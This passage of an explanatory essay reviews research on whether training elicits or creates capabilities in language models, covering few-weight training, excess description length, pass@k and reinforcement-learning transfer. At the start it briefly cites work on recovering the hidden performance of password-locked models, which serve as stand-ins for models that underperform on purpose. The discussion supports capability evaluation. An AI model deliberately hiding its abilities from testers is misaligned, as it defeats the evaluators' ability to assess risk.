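A tester who has no password can still measure how much training it takes to bring out an ability. If very little training leads to success on many held-out tasks, the model probably had most of the ability already. This is the same argument as the one from small hints and wide transfer, but with a model the tester can quantify the help.

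The number of training examples can be a misleading measure of whether a skill was unlocked or taught. On tasks that need a long written answer, Greenblatt and colleagues could often recover most of a model's hidden performance by training it on a single good demonstration. On MMLU, when the models didn't write out their reasoning, recovery took a few hundred examples, even though the models already had the ability there too. MMLU probably took more examples because each multiple-choice answer is one letter, which gives the model far less to learn from than a long demonstration.

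### Training a handful of numbers

Ordinary fine-tuning may change billions of weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues, examines how few weights need to be trained to recover a given share of the *performance gap*, the difference between a model's scores before and after full fine-tuning. If those scores are 40 and 80 per cent, a model that scores 60 per cent has recovered half of the gap.

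Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. The share recovered fitted an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained weights increased. This pattern held across model families and sizes, including reasoning models, and across subjects and types of task.

A hundred weights can't hold enough text for a course in arithmetic. Models often store each weight in 16 bits, so a hundred weights have room for 1,600 bits, or about 200 characters of plain text. They probably hold less in practice. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning stores about 3.95 bits per weight, and at that rate a hundred weights would hold about 50 characters.

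It is enough for a good hint, though. "Put out both groups and count them all" has only 38 characters, and it works because the child already knows what a group is and how to count. Similarly, a hundred weights can have a large effect only by working through all the others, which the original training already set. So the small number is strong evidence that the model had nearly all the pieces of the ability, but the model could still have lacked the method for putting them together.

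The number of weights that must be trained also depends heavily on the kind of training. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model's 7.6 billion weights stayed fixed, and as few as 13 trained numbers controlled all the added adjustments, which were built from patterns in those weights.

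They compared two ways of setting these numbers. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce written solutions. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts the problems itself and gets a reward when its answer is right.

| Numbers trained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 83% | 91% |
| 120 | 84% | 95% |

Supervised fine-tuning needed 100 to 1,000 times as many trained parameters to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a written solution contains many details that don't matter, and nothing marks the ones that do. A reward contains at most one bit, but that bit shows whether the answer was right. A tester who tried only supervised fine-tuning could have concluded that the model was much further from 91 per cent than it was.

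The training was small only in that it adjusted thirteen numbers. The model still made about 90,000 attempts, going through about 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each one per pass.

Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. If so, the training revealed an existing ability. But they also found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models, and they mention reports that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training.

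The 15-point rise from 76 to 91 also calls for caution because the same untrained model scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K in the paper's second set-up, which took its baseline from an earlier study. Some of the rise may therefore come from how the researchers posed the problems or marked the answers. The results on harder tests are more convincing. In the second set-up, training 13 numbers raised the model's average over six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which raised it to 55.2.

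Small amounts of training work better on larger models. Training 16 numbers in a version of Qwen with 3 billion weights recovered only 29 per cent of its gap. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports a sharper contrast. Training on 29 worked solutions from another model substantially improved the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Instruct, while the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights improved little or got worse. The large model may have had more of the ability before training, or it may learn more from 29 examples.

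### Counting what the model absorbed

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring the information that a model takes from its training. Their unit is the bit, and they start from the model's *loss*, a measure of how much the right answer surprises it. If the model gives the right answer a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit. At one quarter the loss is 2 bits, and at one sixteenth it is 4. In general:

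loss = −log₂(probability of the right answer)

To calculate the *excess description length*, the tester records the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it, and adds these losses up. The tester then measures the average loss of the final model on held-out examples, multiplies it by the number of training examples, and subtracts the result:

excess description length = sum of losses before learning − (number of examples × final held-out loss)

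The sum is the model's total loss on the answers while it was still learning. The amount subtracted is the total loss the finished model would have on the same number of new answers. The difference is the information the model absorbed and can use on new examples.

To explain why a sum of losses measures information, Donoway and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, in a code that uses fewer bits for answers to which the model gives a higher probability. After each answer, both train their copies in the same way. At the end Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights. The sum of the losses is the total length of her messages.

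The two invented cases below end with the same held-out loss of 0.5 bits.

| | Unlocked | Taught |
|---|---|---|
| Losses before learning | 4, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 bits | 1,000 examples, averaging 2 bits |
| Sum of losses | 6.5 bits | 2,000 bits |
| Examples × final loss | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 bits | 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 bits |
| Excess description length | 4 bits | 1,500 bits |

Suppose the taught model also started with a loss of 4 bits. Both models would then have given the right answer a probability of about 6 per cent before training and about 71 per cent after it. A tester who compared only those scores would see no difference between the models.

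The unlocked model's figure would be just as low with more than five examples. Another 995 examples at 0.5 bits each would bring the sum to 504 bits and the amount subtracted to 500, which still leaves 4.

But a low figure doesn't always indicate unlocking. If the tester had stopped the taught model after five examples, it would have learned almost nothing and its excess description length would have been close to zero. To tell unlocking from teaching, the tester needs to know how much the model improved for each bit it absorbed. With so few examples, the result also depends a good deal on which ones the tester picked, so Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting the uncertainty.

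### What raises and lowers the figure

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified cases to show how the measure behaves. In one, each question has four possible answers and the "right" one is chosen at random. The model can't do better than one chance in four, so each of 1,000 training examples adds 2 bits, for a total of 2,000. The final model still has a loss of 2 bits per held-out question, so the tester subtracts 2,000 and gets zero, because even if the model has memorised every training answer, nothing it learned carries over to new questions.

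In another case, the model needs only a single example to identify which rule to follow. "What is 2 + 2?" could call for the answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a model may be able to give all three. Suppose it can already follow eight such rules, gives them equal probability, and would produce a different answer under each. The first right answer takes 3 bits to encode and eliminates the other seven rules. The model then makes no more mistakes, so the excess description length is 3 bits.

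This can happen even with a yes-or-no question, but only when the answer is unlikely. If only one of the eight rules gives "yes", and "yes" is right, the answer has a probability of one eighth and again takes 3 bits to encode. Averaged over both possible answers, a yes-or-no question can't provide more than one bit about the rule, although the paper at one point implies that it can.

The eight-rule case describes well how a few bits could unlock a skill. But it assumes the learner already has the right rule, and whether it does is usually what a tester wants to find out.

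A third case involves skills that the test rarely needs. Suppose one problem in fifty involves percentages, and a model that learns to handle them saves 2 bits on each of those problems. The average saving across the whole test is only 0.04 bits per problem. Even if the model learned percentages from nothing, so small an average could make the skill look unlocked. A tester can avoid this by calculating a separate figure for each kind of problem.

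Some abilities require many separate pieces of knowledge. Suppose a task involves *K* equally common concepts, the model learns each one from a single example, and an example of an unfamiliar concept costs *d* bits more than a familiar one. After *n* examples, the expected excess description length is roughly:

*K* × *d* × [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) × e^(−*n*/*K*)]

The table uses 100 concepts and 4 extra bits and compares the result with the unlocked model above. Each row describes models trained on the number of examples shown in that row.

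| Training examples | Unlocked, bits per example | Taught, bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.06 |
| 180 | 0.02 | 1.19 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.40 |

The unlocked model absorbs its 4 bits almost immediately, so the amount absorbed per example only falls. For the taught model, this amount rises at first, because each new concept helps with more of the held-out problems than the little the model knew before would suggest. Early on, the model meets many surprises but its final loss is still high, and that loss comes down only later. The amount per example peaks at around 180 examples, then falls because most further examples repeat concepts the model already knows.

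After ten examples, the taught model has gained less than the unlocked one, so the shape of the training curve is more informative than any one point on it. Even the shape isn't conclusive, because a model that already had 100 skills but needed a separate reminder for each would produce the same curve as a taught model.

### Learning how to answer

The last of the simplified cases is probably the most important in practice. A model often has to learn both how to find answers and how to format them, and it usually learns the formatting first.

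Suppose a model is given a quiz with four options per question. It scores zero because it replies in full sentences and the marking program accepts only a letter. Ten training examples teach it to reply with a letter, and it then scores 25 per cent by guessing. If full fine-tuning would raise the score to 75 per cent, the ten examples have recovered a third of the performance gap. The model may still have no knowledge of the subject, even though the result looks like a partly unlocked skill.

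Another model may have known the answers all along but given them in sentences. The same ten examples would take it straight to 75 per cent, and in this case the training would have revealed an ability. A quick rise in the score therefore needs to be compared with the score that guessing alone would achieve.

Format can also distort the curve. While a model is learning the format, the bits per example may fall, as they do in unlocking, and then rise once it starts to learn the skill. A tester who stops before the rise may conclude that the model had the skill from the start.

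Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the format beforehand with instructions or a few examples in the prompt. A tester can also train a second copy of the model on shuffled answers to estimate how much of the first copy's improvement came from format. A model that doesn't already know which four answers are allowed will learn them even from random answers, much as such answers helped the models that Min and colleagues prompted, so its excess description length will be above zero. The calculation that gave zero assumed that the model already knew the allowed answers.

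### The experiments with real models

*Bits That Count*, a 2026 companion to the theoretical paper, applies the measure to several model families, including versions of Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion weights, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks cover arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

The curves had the two shapes in the table. As the training set grew, the bits absorbed per *token* (a word or piece of a word) fell steadily when training elicited an ability, but rose at first when it taught one. Elicitation also took "orders of magnitude" less information than teaching (a factor of a hundred or more) to reach a comparable score. Sometimes a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance.

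The researchers needed a way to establish which abilities were old without relying on the curves themselves, so they ran a controlled test in which they taught a model a related skill before measuring how it learned the target task. In one version, the earlier skill was multiplication written with operator symbols. A task that had produced the teaching curve now produced the elicitation curve, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When the researchers shuffled the answers, the excess description length dropped to nearly zero.

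The controlled test is the best evidence for the method, because the researchers knew what they had added to the model. It shows that a model with relevant knowledge needs little further training. A tester has to reason in the other direction, inferring from the small amount of training that the ability was already there. That inference also depends on how often models without the ability need just as little training.

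The experiments also examined *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original model unchanged. The best-known adapter method is LoRA. When the task was to elicit an ability, adapters began to do noticeably worse than full fine-tuning above about 0.01 to 0.1 absorbed bits per trainable weight. When the task was to teach one, the limit was above 1 bit. An adapter with a million weights would therefore reach its limit at 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and at more than a million for teaching. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for these limits is still an open question. To predict whether an adapter will be large enough, a developer would also need some idea of whether the task calls for elicitation or teaching.

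### The shortest program

Excess description length measures how much a model absorbed from a particular course of training, which may be more than it needed. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the shortest computer program that gets a model to a chosen score. The model itself doesn't count toward the program's length, but any prompt, training examples or new weights that the program adds do.

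Before any adaptation, the tested models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, was enough to bring one of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 per cent. Getting it to 78.4 per cent took about 1.2 million bits, about 275 times as many.

So the amount of training needed depends greatly on the score the tester chooses. A natural reading is that the short program revealed what the model could already do, and the longer one also built something new. The AI Alignment Forum post *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* similarly suggests that larger fine-tuning runs probably teach a model something new. But there may be a much shorter program, not yet found, that also reaches 78.4 per cent. No general method can find the shortest program, so every figure of this kind is an upper limit. It can show that an ability needs little training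 to bring out, but not that it needs a lot.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also used a control that has no equivalent in research on children. They tried to adapt a copy of Olmo3-7B whose weights were still random, so it had learned nothing. Their best result on GSM8K was 1.1 per cent, compared with 67.6 per cent after the original training. The adaptation alone clearly couldn't have produced most of the higher score.

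Vergara-Browne and colleagues then tested versions that the developers had trained further. For these, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had very little effect on the score. The models now needed little adaptation to show the skill, but their further training had included GSM8K's practice problems, so the skill might have been taught quite recently. A low number of bits can at most indicate that an ability was there before the adaptation under study. The researchers also decline to set a number of bits below which adaptation counts as superficial, because they see no principled way to choose one.

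### New skills can be cheap too

Suppose someone invents a two-digit door code and trains a model to give it when asked. The model can't have known the code. If it gives all 100 possible codes equal probability, the first example takes 6.6 bits to encode, and later ones take none. The excess description length is 6.6 bits, and the number of bits per example falls from the start. By both signs, this counts as unlocking, even though the training taught the model something new.

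A defender of the method could reply that the code is a fact rather than a skill, and that the model could already remember and repeat codes. That is true, but the same reply also applies to new skills made from old ones. A model that can multiply and can reverse a string of digits might need very few bits to learn to multiply two numbers and write the result backwards. Whether it "already had" that skill is the same problem as with Nina's counting and adding.

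The opposite error can come from inefficient training. If the unlocked model had learned more slowly, with losses of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 bits before reaching the same final loss, its excess description length would have been 8 bits instead of 4. Donoway and colleagues accept that the figure depends on the training method, and advise keeping the method the same in any comparison. Their analysis also covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it can't yet explain why 13 numbers did so much more under reinforcement learning. (Whether reinforcement learning mainly makes a model give answers it could already reach now and then is a separate dispute.)

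Loss can also improve when the ability being tested does not. When the smaller Qwen models trained on 29 worked solutions, their loss on held-out text fell, but their reasoning either barely improved or got worse. A measure based on loss would count this as useful learning, even though the models were no better at solving the problems.

A developer worried about a dangerous ability can still use the amount of training needed as a rough estimate of what an outsider would need, if the developer's training was about as efficient as the outsider's would be.

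### What distant tasks would add

Testers calculate excess description length using held-out examples from the same source as the training examples. For a child, most of these would be maintenance tasks, with perhaps some near transfer. A model that had learned only the door code would pass, since the same code would answer the held-out questions. A model that had learned a narrow routine for a single type of word problem would also pass.

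Adding far-transfer tasks would let a tester compare how much the model absorbed with how widely it improved.

| | Improves only on the practised kind of task | Improves on distant tasks as well |
|---|---|---|
| **Few bits absorbed** | The model may have had a narrow skill, or learned a small new one such as the door code | The model very probably had most of the ability, because so few bits could hardly have taught all of it |
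| **Many bits absorbed** | The training probably built a narrow skill, unless it was very inefficient | The training may have built a general ability, or slowly revealed one |

A model can learn a new fact, such as a door code, from a few bits of training, so needing only a few bits doesn't by itself show that a skill was unlocked. But learning a door code won't help the model with geometry. If a few bits of training on word problems improve its geometry and algebra, and it had failed at both before, the training must have drawn on something the model already had.

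The distant tasks need to differ in format too. If they all ask for a letter from A to D, a model that has only learned to reply with a letter will improve on every one. The six tests that Morris and colleagues used help, since they range from school problems to competition mathematics, but they are all mathematics. A tester could add tasks that require a written explanation or a working program, and also give them to the copy trained on shuffled answers.

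The chance of far transfer from a newly built ability was a guess in Nina's case, but researchers could measure it in models. The controlled test in *Bits That Count* already involves a model before and after it learned multiplication, so researchers could give both versions the same few bits of training and see how often each improved on distant problems. If the version that had learned multiplication improved 70 per cent of the time and the other version 5 per cent of the time, then seeing that improvement in a similar model would favour "revealed" over "built" by a factor of 14, compared with about 2.3 for Nina.

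## Do skills gained by reinforcement learning carry over to held-out tasks?

Testers can't yet apply excess description length to reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily to improve models' mathematics and programming. In the usual version, a model attempts a problem such as 17 × 24 + 9 perhaps 16 times. A program compares each final answer with 417 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the others less so. For programming problems, the checker runs the model's code on test cases instead. If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same reward, so training can't favour any of them. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* that the model therefore needs some chance of success at the start.

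Researchers disagree about what this implies. If a model can learn only from its own successes, training may only make rare successes common, revealing an ability the model already had. On the other hand, a model that becomes reliable at two-step problems may begin to solve a few three-step ones, learn from those, and eventually solve problems it could not solve before.

### Giving the model a thousand tries

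One way to look for rare successes is to let the untrained model try each problem many times. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a probability *p* = 0.001 of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 99 per cent chance in 5,000. The share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts is called *pass@k*.

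This is a good way to estimate a model's best performance before the help, because the model starts afresh on each attempt.

Pass@*k*, which counts a question as solved if any of *k* attempts is correct, works badly when guessing is easy. On a quiz with four options per question, a model that guesses at random has a 99 per cent chance of getting a given question right at least once in 16 attempts. *k* also has no natural limit, since even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof.

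Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, one of the mathematics tests, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

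An invented example with 100 problems shows how this can happen.

| | Problems it can ever solve | Chance per attempt on those | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 5% | 4 | 80 |
| After training | 60 | 90% | 54 | 60 |

The trained model is far more useful, but it no longer solves 20 problems that the untrained model could. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that such losses occur on problems the untrained model solved only occasionally. Training narrows the model to one way of answering, so it stops using the rarer way that used to work.

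Yue and colleagues checked whether the models had guessed their correct answers. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The untrained model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had sound reasoning. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test case.

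They also tested a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model. It beat the version without that training at every number of attempts, so the method can detect new abilities when training adds them. Its failure to find any after reinforcement learning is therefore more informative.

The results don't rule out that reinforcement learning builds some new abilities. A model that learned to solve five new problems but lost the ability to solve ten others would also fall behind the untrained model. On one competition, the untrained model could also solve nearly all the problems the trained model solved, but that competition has only 30 problems.

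### What a model can practically reach

A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so in a strict sense it could already produce almost any answer. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore propose the term *accessible support* for the behaviours a model can practically produce with limited attempts, search and training. Training elicits a capability when it makes behaviours already in this set more likely, and creates one when it adds behaviours to the set.

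They describe four situations, or regimes.

| Regime | Before training | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The model already shows the behaviour fairly reliably, and the training examples include it | Make it steadier |
| Tail reweighting | The behaviour is rare but turns up in repeated attempts | Make it common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Success takes a series of unlikely steps, so ordinary attempts hardly ever get there | Get the model through the steps, for example by rewarding each one or by searching |
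| Unsupported | The behaviour is out of reach | Bring in new information, tools or further pretraining |

Tail reweighting is the easiest to mistake for building an ability, because the improvement can be enormous. Developers often set up reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Li and Liu give a formula for the result of perfect training under such a penalty. For a rare behaviour *a* and a common behaviour *b*:

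ln(new odds of *a* against *b*) = ln(old odds) + (reward for *a* − reward for *b*) ÷ penalty weight

Suppose the rare behaviour has a probability of 0.001 and earns a reward of 1, while the common one has a probability of 0.5 and earns nothing. The initial odds of the rare behaviour against the common one are 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, or 1 to 500, and their natural logarithm is −6.2. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the reward gap adds 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. The total is about 3.8, which corresponds to odds of about 44 to 1 in favour of the rare behaviour.

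If every other behaviour also earns nothing, the model's success rate on a single attempt rises from 0.1 per cent to about 96 per cent. Training has only changed how often the model does something it could already do, even though the result looks like a new ability. The change can also be sudden. With a penalty weight of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the common behaviour would still be more than three times as likely as the rare one.

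The formula describes an ideal end point, but in a real training run, the model learns only from the attempts it makes. At 768 attempts per training step, a one-in-a-million success would occur about once every 1,300 training steps. Success can be even rarer when a solution requires several correct steps in a row. If it requires ten and the model gets each right one time in five, the model will complete the solution about once in ten million attempts.

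Accessible support depends on the number of attempts allowed, so two testers can disagree about the same model. If a behaviour has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing on each attempt, a tester who makes 100 attempts will probably miss it, while one who makes 100,000 will probably see it. Li and Liu accept this and describe accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no single correct measurement. Anyone who claims that training created an ability should therefore state the number of attempts, just as anyone making a claim about Nina should state how many reminders the examiner allowed.

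### Starting from no successes

The strongest reply to Yue and colleagues comes from a task that the untrained model never solved. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, adapted an old computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language to describe the factories and wrote new puzzles. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

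A model with 4 billion weights solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because no attempt earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a factory handled correctly. The rate of complete solutions was still below 1 per cent, but that was enough for the researchers to switch to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply, and the final model solved the whole family of puzzles.

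With 100 test puzzles, 128 failures on each would mean that the untrained model's average chance of success was very probably below one in 4,000. It is hard to describe a rise from that rate to 100 per cent as a slight increase in something the model already did often. Partial credit gave the model information about intermediate steps, which fits Li and Liu's barrier-crossing regime well.

The model had presumably learned something about matching patterns from ordinary programming, and its instructions included an explanation of the new language. So the training may have built the ability to solve these puzzles from skills and knowledge the model already had. But on a harder family of puzzles, partial credit never led to a complete solution.

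Practice on other puzzles could replace partial credit, but this depended on the kind of puzzle. Practice on puzzles about more complicated colour patterns led to near-complete success on the target family, while equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary digits didn't help much. This is itself a small transfer result, and it fits Thorndike and Woodworth's findings.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why ordinary training tends to stay within the untrained model's limits. No attempt earns a reward on the problems that most need a new approach, so the model can't learn from those problems without some outside structure.

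### Skills that the model has but can't combine

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on what the model could do beforehand, so the question has no general answer. A tester should measure how often the model already produces complete solutions and whether it can carry out each part when told what to do next.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. The first moves the leading digit to the end, so 48215 becomes 82154. The second adds three to the leading digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 48215 becomes 78215. Applying the first and then the second to 48215 gives 12154. Qu taught small models both operations separately, gave some of them examples of the operations combined, and then used reinforcement learning on combined problems. The results below are for one model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 150 held-out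 problems.

| Practice before reinforcement learning | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 64 attempts, before | 64 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each operation separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6% | 45% | 18% | 48% |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75% | 99% | 89% | 100% |

In the first row, the model could do both operations almost perfectly, yet reinforcement learning never taught it to combine them. In the second, training raised the success rate both on the first attempt and within 64 attempts, which is more than Yue and colleagues usually found. This still doesn't prove that the model gained a new ability, because training could have made some very rare successes common. A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts has only a 6 per cent chance of being solved within 64.

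Another model, Gemma-3-1B, also solved no held-out problems after practising each operation separately, but after reinforcement learning it solved half of them within 64 attempts. Qu found in the records that the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once. At that rate, it had about a 64 per cent chance of solving none of the 150 held-out problems. The score of zero was therefore consistent with rare successes that training could find.

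This may also help explain why two other studies disagree. Qu describes work by Yuan and colleagues (2025), in which models that had learned individual functions then learned unseen combinations of them through reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from chains of two subproblems to chains of three to five, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those, the model didn't improve, even though it had the separate skills. Perhaps the models in the first study happened to produce a few complete solutions early on and those in the second did not.

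Testing the parts separately can also mislead. Some of Qu's models had seen the second operation only in combined examples. They sometimes used it correctly in a complete solution but almost always failed when asked to do it alone, so a tester who relied on the separate test would have concluded that they couldn't do it at all.

### Harder versions, combinations and new methods

None of these experiments settles how far a trained skill carries over. To test this, Sun, Cao and colleagues used a different programming task, in which the model had to write a program that simulates balls bouncing in a moving or rotating container and reports where a ball is at a given time. They trained the 4-billion-weight model on 6,000 basic problems of six kinds, such as rotating containers, gravity and several balls at once. The model could solve a few of these problems before training, so the results don't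 show how well an ability built from nothing would transfer.

| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| New problems at the practised level | 70–85% |
| Easy variations, slightly harder than practice | 50–75% |
| Medium variations | 15–50% |
| Hard variations | Under 10% |
| Two practised features combined, such as a moving container and gravity | 60–70% |
| Situations needing a new kind of solution, such as a ball whose path repeats perfectly | Near zero |

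Before training, the model had solved almost none of the harder or combined problems. The results for combined features are impressive because the training had covered each feature only separately. But the features may be easy to combine. Someone who has written code for gravity and code for a moving container can often put both in the same program without devising a new method.

Mathematics may offer fewer such shortcuts. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had earlier set up the same three kinds of test with 40 types of mathematics problem. In a test on harder problems, a model that had practised counting rectangles in an octagon had to count them in a twelve-sided figure. In a test on combining skills, a model practised finding common factors of whole numbers and, separately, solving polynomial equations, and then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

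The third kind requires a new method. In training, the model counts the five-letter words it can make from three *c*'s, two *a*'s and two *t*'s, which it can do by going through the cases. In the test, it has to count the words of length *n* it can make from *n* − 1 copies each of three letters. Going through the cases soon becomes impractical as *n* grows, but there is a shortcut. With unlimited letters there would be 3^*n* words, and only three of these use one letter *n* times, so the answer is 3^*n* − 3.

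Training produced notable gains on the harder versions, limited gains on the combinations and little or no gain on problems that needed a new method. The two sets of experiments therefore had different results on combinations but similar results on problems that needed a new method.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for the combinations. A transfer test therefore gives stronger evidence of a flexible skill when the model practises the individual skills and is tested on combinations than when it is done the other way around.

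All these tasks are similar on most of the dimensions used to study transfer in humans, such as setting and format, and differ mainly in the method they require. The trained models were also small. Larger models might find the new methods more often, but those methods might equally have been in their pretraining data, which would make any success harder to interpret.

### From mathematics to law and medicine

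Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested transfer between whole subjects by comparing 18 publicly available models with their versions before reinforcement learning. The 16 tests covered mathematics, programming, and knowledge-intensive subjects such as law, finance and medicine. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points in the areas they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in other areas.

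Individual models varied widely around these averages. One gained 30 points in its own area and lost 23 outside it, while six of the 18 improved outside their own areas. The models also differed in their training methods and data, so Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one small model in the same way, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. None of the copies improved significantly across the other two areas taken together. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in that area and improved at programming, but got worse at the knowledge-intensive tests.

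Hu and colleagues suggest that gains carry over when two areas use similar patterns of reasoning. Mathematics and programming both involve exact steps in a fixed order, whereas a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence. This explanation is plausible, but two of their results fit it less well. Among the publicly available models, those trained on programming improved more at mathematics (15.4 points) than at programming (9.5 points). The copy trained on knowledge-intensive problems got better at mathematics but worse at knowledge-intensive tests.

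The researchers had filtered mathematics problems out of that last copy's training. The training can hardly have taught the model much mathematics, and more likely brought out what it already knew. The same argument applied to Tzuriel's second graders, who improved at arithmetic after an hour of picture puzzles.

In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that work by typing commands into a computer. They trained one agent with reinforcement learning on only two of eight areas, debugging and system administration. It solved 49 per cent of about 300 held-out tasks from all eight areas, compared with 32 per cent before reinforcement learning and 54 per cent after training on all eight. In data handling, an area it had not been trained on, its success rate rose from 29 to 48 per cent.

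To see what had changed, Yao and colleagues used another model to mark which of 60 skills, such as installing a package, appeared in the agent's work on 589 tasks before and after training. Skills that had tended to appear together still did so, with a correlation of 0.83 between the patterns before and after training. But tasks that had called on similar skills before training often no longer did, with a correlation of only 0.27. The researchers conclude that training mostly reorganised how the agent used skills it already had.

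A predefined list of 60 skills misses any skill that isn't on it, and recording that a skill appeared doesn't show whether the agent used it well. Some of the fall to 0.27 may also be chance, because an agent may approach the same task differently each time. Comparing two runs of the untrained agent would show how large this variation is. Still, the results fit the wide transfer from two areas to eight, since training on debugging probably didn't teach many separate data-handling skills.

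### When the held-out task isn't new

A task that developers keep out of reinforcement learning may not be new to the model, because the pretraining data may have included a website with the problem and its solution.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked whether models had memorized problems from MATH-500, a popular mathematics benchmark, by giving them the first part of a problem and letting them continue. One problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, asking when 2^24 is a perfect *n*th power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

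The table shows what happened when models saw the first 60 per cent of each problem.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: completed the question exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: gave the right answer | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| Newer problems: completed the question exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Newer problems: gave the right answer | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Even good mathematical ability isn't enough to reliably answer a question after reading only the first part of it, so the Qwen model must have seen many of these problems before. Its failure on the newer problems confirms this.

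This helps to explain why several researchers had reported that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this on MATH-500 by using a virtual coin toss to decide the reward for each attempt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved noticeably, while a Llama model gained little or got worse.

Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from something the model already had. This is the extreme case of the argument from small hints. Part of the improvement had to do only with format. The untrained Qwen model did much worse when the researchers put the questions in its official chat format, and training largely brought it back to its level without that format. Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining effect of random rewards to the recall of memorised problems.

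Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model's performance on long, randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which it could not have seen before, but random rewards did not. If the model's general strength at mathematics had made random rewards work on MATH-500, they should have worked here too. The comparison is imperfect because long calculations differ from MATH-500 problems in more than being new. Changing the numbers in MATH-500 problems would come closer to varying only whether the model had seen them.

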